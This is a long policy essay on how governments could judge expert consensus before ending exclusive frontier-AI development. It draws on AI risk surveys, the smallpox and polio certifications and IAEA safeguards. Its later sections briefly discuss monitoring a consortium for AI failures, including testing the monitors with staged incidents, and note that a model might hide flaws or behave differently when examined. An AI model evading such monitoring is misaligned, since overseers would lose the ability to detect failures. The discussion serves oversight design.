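Survey results can depend heavily on which experts are asked. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who have published at leading AI venues, most recently in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Many of them have never worked on alignment. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead draws on 272 people, nearly all with at least two years' work on AI risk. This group knows the subject better, but it is likely to underrepresent people who think the danger is imaginary, since they are unlikely to choose such work. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much answers can differ between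 groups. Asked for the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023. The audience at a Harvard event, answering nearly the same question, had a median between 40% and 60%.

Finke considers asking an appointed council how likely a catastrophe such as extinction would be over the next 25 years, with and without an agreement to limit AI. That question covers what governments care about, but a state might be more or less cautious than the council, or care more about unemployment. The council could instead judge narrower technical questions. Experts would answer those more reliably, but governments would still have to work out how the answers should affect their decision.

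Small differences in wording also matter. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected this in *Introducing LEAP* after criticism in posts such as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

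Governments cannot set the share of experts who must agree without knowing how strongly the others disagree. Suppose 95 of 100 experts estimate that opening development adds a 0.1% risk, and five estimate 30%. In a vote, 95% would agree that the risk is below 1%, but the average estimate would be 1.6%. Experts should give probabilities as well as votes, and dissenters should explain their reasons, so that governments can judge whether the dissenters are being stubborn or have noticed something the others missed.

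### Surveys, panels and assessments

A survey is cheap and anonymous, and anyone can repeat it. But respondents may not have read the evidence, and many people ignore the invitation. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), only 10% of those invited to the latest AI Impacts survey replied. Of the respondents who answered the question about extinction or disempowerment, 51% put the chance at 10% or more. Among everyone invited, the share could in theory be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Most groups replied at similar rates in the previous round, so the real uncertainty is probably much smaller.

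An appointed panel can read all the evidence and question the people who produced it, but its conclusions depend heavily on who appoints it. In 1989, a British working party on BSE, or mad cow disease, concluded that the risk to humans was remote. None of its four members specialised in such diseases. Their report warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong, but ministers mostly repeated the reassurance. More than 170 people in Britain later died of the human form of the disease.

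In its assessments, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. Rating the two separately keeps readers from mistaking agreement for evidence. The IPCC then combines the ratings into a level of confidence. Where it can estimate a probability, it uses fixed terms such as "very likely", which means at least 90%.

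The IPCC's scale would be too coarse for low AI risks. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0% to 1%, so it couldn't distinguish between the earlier thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. The process is also slow. Governments approve the summaries line by line, and the IPCC didn't call human influence on warming "unequivocal" until 2021, 31 years after its first report.

An assessment body still suits the decision best, because the experts who write its reports must show the evidence behind each judgement. A survey could then check whether their views are typical of their field.

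### Where opinion stands

Recent surveys cover AI's risks and effects in general, and the answers vary widely. None covers whether a particular alignment method is good enough to let more developers build frontier AI. The table compares the latest AI Impacts survey with the study of 272 risk specialists, reported in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, and with a survey by the publication Cybernews, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

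| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,489 AI researchers, December 2024 | Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Average 18%; 26% of respondents said 25% or more |
| 272 specialists in AI risk, late 2025 | Chance that each of 24 risks causes a catastrophe by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | AI's long-term effect on humanity | 48.5% good, 29.1% bad |

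The specialists in the second row counted $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so their result is less alarming than it looks beside the first row. They answered in three anonymous rounds and could read each other's reasoning before revising their estimates, a procedure called the Delphi method. Even so, they didn't agree on what to worry about most. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, appeared on only 26.8% of their top-three lists.

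AI researchers have become more worried about AI. In the AI Impacts surveys, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI described this as a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", which leaves out disempowerment.

Researchers have become more worried about AI, but they do not agree about what to do. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. In the Cybernews survey, almost 40% wanted the most advanced AI slowed, but there were only 103 respondents, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

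Forecasters disagree even about things they will soon be able to check. In spring 2026, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028.

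Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thinks current alignment strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, who helped develop the idea of guaranteed safe AI, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. But Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

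The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which synthesises research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, writers, advisers or the governments that supported it. The first edition, published in January 2025, recorded that some experts considered a loss of control implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Finke proposes surveying experts in the United States and China on which methods are most promising, but expects no clear majority at present.

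### How many independent opinions there are

Even if nearly all experts agreed, counting them would exaggerate the strength of the evidence. Many trained in the same departments, read the same papers, test the same models, and work or hope to work for the same few employers. If one is wrong, others are likely to be wrong in the same way.

Suppose n experts estimate the risk of opening, their errors are typically the same size, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

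n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the errors of 100 experts have a correlation of 0.2, their estimates are equivalent to 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent opinions. If each expert is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, averaging 100 independent estimates would reduce the error to 1 point, but averaging these correlated estimates reduces it only to about 4.6 points. That error is far too large for a decision that depends on whether the risk is above or below 1%.

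Inviting more experts of the same kind hardly helps. A thousand would still count as just under five independent experts, because the total cannot exceed 1/ρ. But if the original 100 came from five groups of 20, with errors unrelated between groups, they would count as about 21.

Nobody knows how strongly AI researchers' errors are correlated. Agreement alone doesn't show that they are, since experts may agree because they have all checked a sound proof. To find out why experts agree, governments could ask each one which evidence persuaded them and what they checked themselves. If 90 out of 100 cite the consortium's own report, governments have learned little beyond what is in it.

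### When the experts work for the monopoly

The people who know most about frontier models would work for the consortium. Researchers at frontier companies are already scarce in expert surveys, making up 4% of the risk specialists who named an employer. They are probably also under-represented in the AI Impacts surveys, which recruit from venues where their companies publish less and less. If the consortium published almost nothing, a survey of published authors would include hardly anyone who had worked on a frontier model.

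Asking insiders doesn't solve the problem, since their pay depends on the consortium. The direction of this bias is hard to predict. They might want to prolong the monopoly to protect a secure job, or end it so they could found their own companies.

AI company staff don't always defend their employers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research conducted with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at at least 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts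 and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

A consortium's staff should vote by secret ballot, and governments should report the staff's answers separately from those of outsiders who have seen the same evidence. Agreement between the two groups would be much stronger evidence than a large majority in either. If the staff are more worried than the outsiders, the monopoly should continue until someone explains why.

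### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists once voluntarily stopped a line of research and later agreed to resume it. In the early 1970s, they learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as adding tumour-virus genes to bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

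In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California to discuss recombinant DNA research. They had almost no data on the hazards, so they could not agree that the research was safe. Nearly all of them did agree on precautions that became stricter as the suspected danger of an experiment rose, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines in June 1976 and relaxed them in December 1978 and several more times in the early 1980s.

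Much of the evidence that changed minds concerned K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. It soon disappeared from the guts of volunteers who swallowed it. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that adding genes was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic. NIH scientists then tested a deliberately bad case by putting DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice, into K-12 and giving the bacteria to mice. Their results, published in 1979, showed that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

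The historian Susan Wright argued in 1986 that this consensus was narrower than it appeared. The Falmouth participants had agreed about epidemics caused by one weak strain, K-12, but had not settled whether it might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria or harm the people handling it. Other critics pointed out that the organisers of Asilomar had left biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda, and that most of the voters wanted to do the research. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons.

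The consensus on recombinant DNA accidents has held up well, with no known epidemic from the technology in the fifty years since. But biologists could build something close to their worst case in a sealed laboratory and test it on mice, and many laboratories could check each other's results. A consortium testing frontier AI would have neither advantage.

### Consensus as a condition

Requiring a consensus prevents any one faction from declaring the danger over. The consortium could not certify itself, and a government eager for economic growth could not rely on one friendly adviser. States would also accept the decision more readily if their own scientists had taken part, but the present pool of experts is drawn from too few regions for that. Of the risk specialists who reported their region, 79% were from North America or Europe and 8% were from Asia.

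The main drawback is that a minority can block the decision. If 90% must agree, just over 10% can prolong the monopoly indefinitely, even if no one manufactures doubt. In the AI Impacts survey, 26% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or more. If half of them never changed their minds, the 90% threshold could not be met.

Evidence wouldn't change some optimists' minds either. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover and that centralised control of AI is the biggest danger. Someone with that view might vote to end a monopoly whatever the tests showed. Governments should ask every expert in advance which results would change their answer, and give little weight to those who can't name any.

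A consensus can also be wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, so it is hard to know how far to trust their probabilities. With the record of correct predictions described earlier, governments could give more weight to experts who had forecast the failures of previous models.

The policy analyst Dean Ball objects to the idea of a ban "until proven safe". Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, quotes him as saying that he doesn't understand how existing research could proceed under one. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". That is a fair defence of a public statement, but a treaty would need definitions. Mowshowitz, who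 signed the statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and would ask for an acceptably low risk instead. Experts are more likely to agree on whether a system meets that standard, provided that governments have already decided what risk is acceptable.

### Public consent

Scientists can estimate a risk, but they have no special authority to accept it on everyone's behalf. The public may also refuse a technology that scientists consider safe. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reported that 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 10% of the public.

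Polls are a poor way to measure consent because the answer depends on the question. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted AI development to slow down but very few wanted it to stop completely. In the same month, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, about two-thirds of likely voters supported a bill that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports a poll in six Western countries in which 45% to 51% favoured a pause and 31% to 40% wanted work on more powerful models to continue.

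The dispute over recombinant DNA research offers a better model. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board of ordinary citizens. The board questioned scientists on both sides for several months, then recommended allowing the work with more precautions than the NIH required, and the council agreed. Governments could set up similar boards before ending exclusive development, but many countries would need one, including some with no AI industry.

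## Certifying the eradication of smallpox and polio

Experts can agree that a danger has passed only after someone has searched for it properly and found nothing. Health authorities have the most practice at this, because they have had to decide whether a disease was gone based only on an absence of cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) correctly certified that smallpox had been eradicated. The certification for one type of polio was also correct, but the decision based on it went badly wrong.

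### Searching for the last case of smallpox

Smallpox was unusually easy to look for. Nearly everyone who spread it had a visible rash, and the virus did not live in animals or lie dormant in people. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter of WHO's history of the campaign, explains that a lack of visible cases could therefore be taken to mean that smallpox was absent.

In 1967, a group of WHO experts chose a waiting period of two years after the last known case, during which a country had to keep searching. They adopted the figure without much discussion, and the chapter calls it arbitrary, but experience supported it. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, searchers found new outbreaks after the disease seemed to have stopped, but always within 34 weeks. WHO's smallpox staff later thought that one year would be enough where searching was intensive, but kept the two-year period.

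A long period without known cases could partly make up for weak searching. Most of West Africa had cut back its searches by 1972, but by 1976 the region had gone six years without a known case. Smallpox survives only by passing from person to person, so it would have had to infect many hundreds of people to last that long. Health workers would probably have noticed that many cases, since they had noticed outbreaks of Lassa fever and Ebola within months.

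The last countries to eliminate smallpox, including India, Bangladesh and Somalia, searched house to house for cases several times. Assessment teams then revisited a random sample of places to check that the searchers had done their work.

WHO also wanted evidence that the searchers would recognise the effects of smallpox. In West Africa, they looked for pockmarks on children up to age 15. Some of the older children must have caught smallpox while it was still common, so a team that found no scars had probably not looked carefully. *Smallpox* reports similar surveys in India in 1977. National teams there found pockmarks on 38 of 224,297 schoolchildren, which makes it more believable that the 271,897 preschool children they examined had none.

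The milder form of smallpox rarely left scars, so where it had been common, officials tracked chickenpox instead of scars. A system that detected most chickenpox cases would probably detect smallpox too.

Some officials had reasons to hide cases. In parts of India, health officers who reported smallpox risked punishment, because a case suggested that they had vaccinated badly. Offering a reward encouraged junior staff to bypass these officers and report cases themselves. WHO set a worldwide reward of $1,000 in 1978, and nobody collected it. Searchers also asked villagers whether they had heard of the reward and how much it was, to check whether earlier teams had visited.

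The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, in the Somali town of Merca. His rash appeared on 26 October 1977. According to *Smallpox Eradication*, health workers found and contained more than 3,000 cases in that final outbreak. In 1978 and 1979, WHO's partner laboratories tested nearly 9,000 specimens, mostly from people with chickenpox, and found no natural smallpox.

### Who judged the evidence

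Each country that had recently had smallpox, or was at special risk, prepared a file on its campaign, its reporting system and its searches. International commissions then visited most of these countries for a few weeks each. Commission members could examine only a tiny part of the population, so they judged whether the country's own system would have found a case if there had been one. They chose for themselves which villages to visit.

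The first commission, for South America in 1973, examined the records superficially and recommended that routine vaccination continue as before. Its chairman was a senior health official from Brazil, the main country under review. WHO's staff then stopped appointing chairmen from the countries under review and recruited members from neighbouring countries, which would suffer if smallpox was still there. In Indonesia, the Australian and Malaysian members at first doubted that the disease was gone. WHO's staff welcomed this, because other countries would be more likely to believe sceptics who had changed their minds.

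Later commissions had to either declare themselves satisfied or list the specific measures that would satisfy them, so they could not withhold approval indefinitely without giving a reason. The same rule would be useful for ending a monopoly on AI.

WHO recognised that it had a stake in its campaign's success, so a Global Commission of outside scientists made the final judgement. International commissions certified 63 countries, the Global Commission assessed another 16 by other means, and 121 countries and territories sent signed statements that they had been free of smallpox for at least two years. The Global Commission concluded in December 1979 that smallpox was gone, and the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared it eradicated on 8 May 1980.

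The 1979 certificate of smallpox eradication rested on an incomplete history. WHO learned only in 1984 that an old form of inoculation with live smallpox had started outbreaks in China in the mid-1960s, several years after the country's supposed last case. The certificate was still correct, because those outbreaks had ended long before 1979.

### The virus in laboratories

Janet Parker caught smallpox in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, and later died. She was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, where researchers had been working with the virus. WHO treated the outbreak like an imported case, so it did not restart the two-year wait.

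WHO had deliberately defined eradication as the end of the disease, not of the virus. Inspectors could verify that people had stopped catching smallpox, but they could not check every laboratory freezer. According to *Smallpox*, the number of laboratories with the virus fell from 76 to 6 by May 1980, and only two are now known to have it, one in Russia and one in the United States. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* notes that the World Health Assembly set a date in 1999 for destroying the remaining stocks, which passed. A certificate for AI would have a similar gap, since inspectors could examine the systems in use but not every stored copy of a dangerous model.

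### Why silence is weaker evidence for polio

Poliovirus has three types, and most people who catch any of them have no symptoms. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024) puts the rate of paralysis at 1 in 200 infections for type 1 and 1 in 2,000 for type 2. By the rule of three, there is a 5% chance that 600 type 1 infections, or 6,000 type 2 infections, would paralyse nobody. If doctors notice only half of the paralysed children, there is the same chance that they would notice no paralysis from 1,200 type 1 infections, or 12,000 type 2 infections.

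Polio commissions have therefore waited longer than two years. *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs* traces the three-year rule to the Americas, which were certified in 1994 after three years without a detected case. A 1996 probability model by Eichner and Dietz supported the rule. Under the model, three years without a case gave 95% confidence that the virus had stopped circulating, provided that doctors had found every paralysed child.

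In *Modeling undetected live poliovirus circulation after apparent interruption of transmission*, Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues (2015) point out that the early models described hypothetical populations and assumed perfect detection, and that some required waits of up to four years. *Global certification of wild poliovirus eradication* describes a later model of places in India, Nigeria, Tajikistan and Israel. It gave waits of six months to three years for 95% confidence, depending on the type of virus and how many people were immune. Weaker surveillance lengthened the wait, and testing sewage could shorten it.

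Polio may be especially hard to rule out in small communities. In a 2017 model by Vallejo and colleagues, the virus could circulate undetected for unusually long periods in populations of 10,000 or fewer. Kalkowska, Duintjer Tebbens and Thompson rebuilt the model in *Another look at silent circulation of poliovirus in small populations* (2018) and found a similar trend in the gaps between detected cases.

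A 95% standard is also too weak to apply separately to many places. If twenty populations each had an independent 5% chance of still carrying the virus, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did.

To tell whether a lack of reported polio cases means the virus is absent, health workers look for acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limpness in the limbs that has many other causes. Molodecky and Sutter use a standard of at least two non-polio cases a year for every 100,000 children under 15, with adequate stool samples from at least 80% of patients. A country that reports far fewer is probably missing cases, so its lack of reported polio is not reassuring. Afghanistan investigated 4,325 cases of acute flaccid paralysis in the first 32 weeks of 2026, and laboratories confirmed 19 as wild polio, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises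 to 19* (2026).

Sewage tests have a similar built-in check. Sewage usually contains harmless relatives of poliovirus, so a site where laboratories rarely find any virus of this family is probably a poor place to sample. In many high-risk countries, fewer than 30% of samples contain one.

Protection against a danger can also hide it. Egypt vaccinates more than 95% of its children. During an outbreak that began in 2020 and lasted about two years, it found type 2 poliovirus in 31 sewage samples but no children paralysed by it. The vaccine had prevented paralysis without stopping the virus from spreading. A consortium's restrictions could likewise hide an AI's misalignment by preventing the harm that would reveal it.

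### Certified types, and a relapse in Nigeria

Independent national, regional and global certification bodies for polio meet regularly to review data on immunity, surveillance and laboratories (Datta, Tangermann and colleagues, 2017, *National, Regional and Global Certification Bodies for Polio Eradication*).

The global commission certified the eradication of wild poliovirus type 2 in September 2015, 16 years after it was last detected, and of wild type 3 in 2019, almost seven years after the last case. Type 3's last known refuges included Borno and Yobe, two states in north-eastern Nigeria. *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019* reports that models of these two states supported the decision to certify type 3 eradicated.

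A lack of known cases had already proved misleading in Borno. In August 2016, after two years without a known case of wild polio, Nigeria reported that type 1 had paralysed two children in the state. The virus was most closely related to a strain last seen in Borno in 2011, so it had probably circulated undetected for about five years. Nigeria had not yet met the three-year rule, but five years of hidden spread is longer than the rule allows for. The rule depends on health workers being able to reach children, and fighting with the armed group Boko Haram kept health workers out of much of Borno.

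Wild poliovirus type 1 still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reported 42 Afghan cases for the year by 23 October, twice as many as in all of 2025. Pakistan confirmed its sixth case of the year in early October, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026). In August, Pakistan had only three cases but 118 positive sewage samples, so a commission that looked only at paralysis would have badly underestimated the spread. A waiting period for type 1 cannot begin until the virus disappears from both sewage and children.

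### The 2016 vaccine switch

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. Where too few children are immune, that virus can spread and regain the ability to paralyse. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), which runs the campaign, attributes more than 90% of the cases in such outbreaks to the vaccine's type 2 component (*OPV Cessation*). Once wild type 2 poliovirus was gone, that component seemed to do more harm than good. Within about two weeks in April 2016, 155 countries and territories replaced the three-type vaccine with one that covered only types 1 and 3.

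GPEI had set conditions for the switch in advance, and early reviews found that it had largely met them. Molodecky and Sutter checked the conditions again eight years later.

| Condition | What they found |
|---|---|
| Certificate that wild type 2 was gone | Met in September 2015 |
| No lasting outbreaks of vaccine-derived type 2 | Not met; Nigeria reported one in Borno in April 2016 |
| Surveillance able to find outbreaks | Not met; seven were spreading unnoticed |
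| Enough type 2 vaccine in reserve for outbreaks | Not met; 519 million doses instead of the 750 million first planned |
| Injected vaccine, which contains no live virus, in every country that used the oral one | Not met; only about half of the doses were available |
| Removal of all leftover vaccine within three months | Not met in several countries |

GPEI knew about the shortage of injected vaccine by 2015 and went ahead anyway, but it could not have known about the hidden outbreaks. Judging by the number of mutations in the virus, the outbreak in the Philippines began around March 2014, but nobody detected it until June 2019.

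In the first two years, only four countries had outbreaks. Sutter's early article for WHO, *Study shows “the switch” was a success*, called the exchange of vaccines a major achievement but warned of remaining challenges. The number of paralysed children then rose sharply.

| May to April | Cases of vaccine-derived type 2 | Countries with cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 84 | 7 |
| 2019–20 | 544 | 21 |
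| 2020–21 | Over 1,000 | 24 |
| 2021–22 | 758 | 20 |
| 2022–23 | 601 | 20 |

By spring 2024, vaccine-derived type 2 poliovirus had paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries since the switch, compared with 318 cases in 15 countries from January 2010 to April 2016. GPEI had also spent more than $1.8 billion responding to outbreaks. Sutter co-wrote the official evaluation, which concluded that "the switch was a failure". The draft that GPEI (2024) published in April had called it "an unqualified failure".

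The switch prevented some harm. The old vaccine also directly paralysed around 200 to 400 people a year, and up to 38% of those cases came from type 2. Removing type 2 could therefore have prevented at most about 1,200 such cases in eight years. If outbreaks had continued at their earlier rate, they would have paralysed about 400 children in that time, so the switch was followed by roughly 2,900 extra cases. Even the highest estimate of cases prevented is less than half that number.

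Molodecky and Sutter blame the failure mainly on GPEI's inability to stop outbreaks. Pakistan and Syria quickly ended their first ones with large vaccination campaigns, but Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not. Stopping an outbreak required more live type 2 vaccine, which could start another. Of the 26 strains that emerged in the Congo after the switch, 22 came from vaccine used inside the country. Meanwhile, more and more children were growing up without the protection the old vaccine had given.

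Going back was difficult because manufacturers had stopped making the type 2 component and strict safety rules limited its handling. GPEI had no alternative plan and had never defined what would count as failure, so its leaders had no agreed point for changing course. In the third and fourth years, they used about 110 million doses of outbreak vaccine a year, even though cases increased more than sixfold.

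The certificate was correct, because wild type 2 poliovirus has not returned. But it covered only the wild virus, and withdrawing the vaccine safely also depended on stopping vaccine-derived virus. Governments could make the same mistake with AI if they let other developers build their own models because of a correct finding about the consortium's models.

Molodecky and Sutter want GPEI to end every lasting outbreak, as well as obtain certification that the wild virus is eradicated, before the oral vaccines against types 1 and 3 are withdrawn. They recommend considering withdrawal in low-risk regions first, buying outbreak vaccine for more than five years afterwards, defining failure in advance and reviewing progress every three months. A mistake with type 1 would be worse than one with type 2, because type 1 paralyses ten times as large a share of the people it infects.

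### What an absence of AI failures could show

A consortium that reported no serious failures would need to show that its monitors would have caught one. Health workers check polio surveillance by counting children paralysed for other reasons. Polio vaccine doesn't affect that number, so a fall suggests poor surveillance. Counting minor AI failures would not be enough, because a fall could mean either poor monitoring or better alignment.

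Inspectors could instead secretly add staged incidents to the consortium's records and count how many the monitors reported. If the monitors missed half of them, a year without a reported failure would be weak evidence that none had occurred. As with planted flaws in audits, monitors that catch most staged incidents might still miss many real failures.

The consortium's staff might hide failures for the same reason India's health officers did. Governments could offer a large reward to the first person who reports a serious failure that inspectors then confirm. The reward would cost little if there were no serious failures to find.

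Certification can also change the risk, because the ability to respond may weaken afterward. In Nigeria, the ability to run vaccination campaigns declined after wild polio disappeared. Once exclusive development ends, governments might similarly cut spending on AI inspectors, and the consortium's best engineers might leave for its new competitors. Governments should therefore decide, before opening development, which results would make them restore the restrictions. They should also keep the inspectors and chip monitoring they would need to restore them.

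The comparison with disease has serious limits. A virus has to keep infecting people to survive, so each year without a case is evidence that it has gone. But a flaw in an AI model's weights can have no effect for years and then cause a failure when the right situation arises. In this respect, it resembles tuberculosis more than smallpox. According to WHO's history, a test based on visible illness would not work for tuberculosis, which can lie dormant in people for decades.

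Virologists know roughly how many polio infections there are for each paralysed child, but nobody knows how many hidden flaws there are for each visible AI failure, and that ratio could change with every model. Unlike a virus, a model might also behave differently because someone is looking for its flaws.

Finally, smallpox and wild polio were fixed targets. Wild poliovirus type 3 is the same virus today as when the commission certified its eradication, but AI developers keep building new kinds of systems. A certificate for AI would have to name the systems and the level of capability it covered, and it should lapse when developers go beyond them.

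## The IAEA's broader conclusion about hidden nuclear activity

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, has to judge governments that could plan to hide a secret weapons programme from it. This differs from the search for smallpox, in which health officers sometimes hid cases but the virus itself couldn't plan to avoid the searchers. The IAEA's safeguards are the technical measures it uses to check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its strongest finding about a state, called the broader conclusion, is that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful activities, including any the state had not declared.

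### Iraq in 1991

Iraq was a party to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, and accounted for the material Iraq had declared there.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. They found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not been visiting. Iraq had also used electromagnetic separation, a method from the 1940s that other countries had abandoned as inefficient, so few people were looking for it. When inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away, Iraqi soldiers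 fired warning shots.

The earlier inspections were broadly right about the declared material but revealed almost nothing about the rest of the country. A consortium's declared models could likewise pass every test while a separate team trained an undeclared one.

### Two conclusions and the access they need

The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) distinguishes two main conclusions. The narrower one is that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The IAEA can draw it only if it finds no sign that a state diverted declared material or secretly produced more at a declared facility. To draw the broader conclusion, the IAEA must also find no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities anywhere in the state.

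The narrower conclusion requires a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which obliges a state to report its nuclear material and admit inspectors. This agreement gives the IAEA the authority to check that the report is complete, but few tools for doing so. The IAEA therefore draws the broader conclusion only if the state also has an Additional Protocol, an agreement whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997. Under a protocol, the state must also report on uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit many more places, usually on 24 hours' notice.

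An Additional Protocol can lead a state to disclose hidden nuclear activity before inspectors find it. In 2004, a few months after its protocol took effect, South Korea disclosed that some of its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. The IAEA investigated, and in 2008 it first drew the broader conclusion for South Korea.

The IAEA can reach the narrower conclusion, that a state's declared material remained in peaceful activities, even when it strongly suspects the state of hiding other nuclear activity. It reached that conclusion about Syria for 2023, although it also thought it very likely that a building Israel destroyed there in 2007 was a reactor Syria should have declared. It reached the same conclusion about Iran that year despite unresolved questions about undeclared material. A government that read only this conclusion could badly misjudge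 either country.

El Balad, an Egyptian news site, reported the counts from the IAEA's statement for 2025.

| Agreements in force | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| The same agreements, evaluation still under way | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
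| Comprehensive agreement only | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated exemption for small quantities | 11 | None |
| No comprehensive agreement, though the treaty requires one | 3 | None |

The IAEA treated Iran separately. In the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the treaty, it checks only selected facilities, and in India, Israel and Pakistan it checks only the items listed in their agreements. It has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and draws no conclusion there. It therefore makes no claim about hidden activity in any country known or widely believed to have nuclear weapons.

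### From declarations to a yearly finding

The process starts with the state's own declarations of its material, facilities and plans. Inspectors then compare the records with what they can count, weigh and measure. Over a given period, the material unaccounted for is:

opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The result should be close to zero, but measurement errors make it imprecise. If a large plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors also use cameras and seals to detect anyone removing material.

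Inspectors look for undeclared work by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories examine for microscopic particles. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show, sometimes years later, whether someone enriched uranium or separated plutonium. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

Analysts in Vienna add satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 2,800 satellite images and more than 24,000 verified seals in 2025.

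A team of evaluators for each state checks whether all this is consistent. They consider how the state could obtain material for a bomb and look for signs of each route. The IAEA has to resolve any gap between a declaration and a satellite image, though a gap does not prove cheating. A committee then reviews the team's findings. If the evaluation is complete and the IAEA has found nothing that "in its judgement" would raise a safeguards concern, it can draw the broader conclusion. The IAEA sends its yearly report to the board and repeats the evaluation the next year.

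### How long it takes and what a state gains

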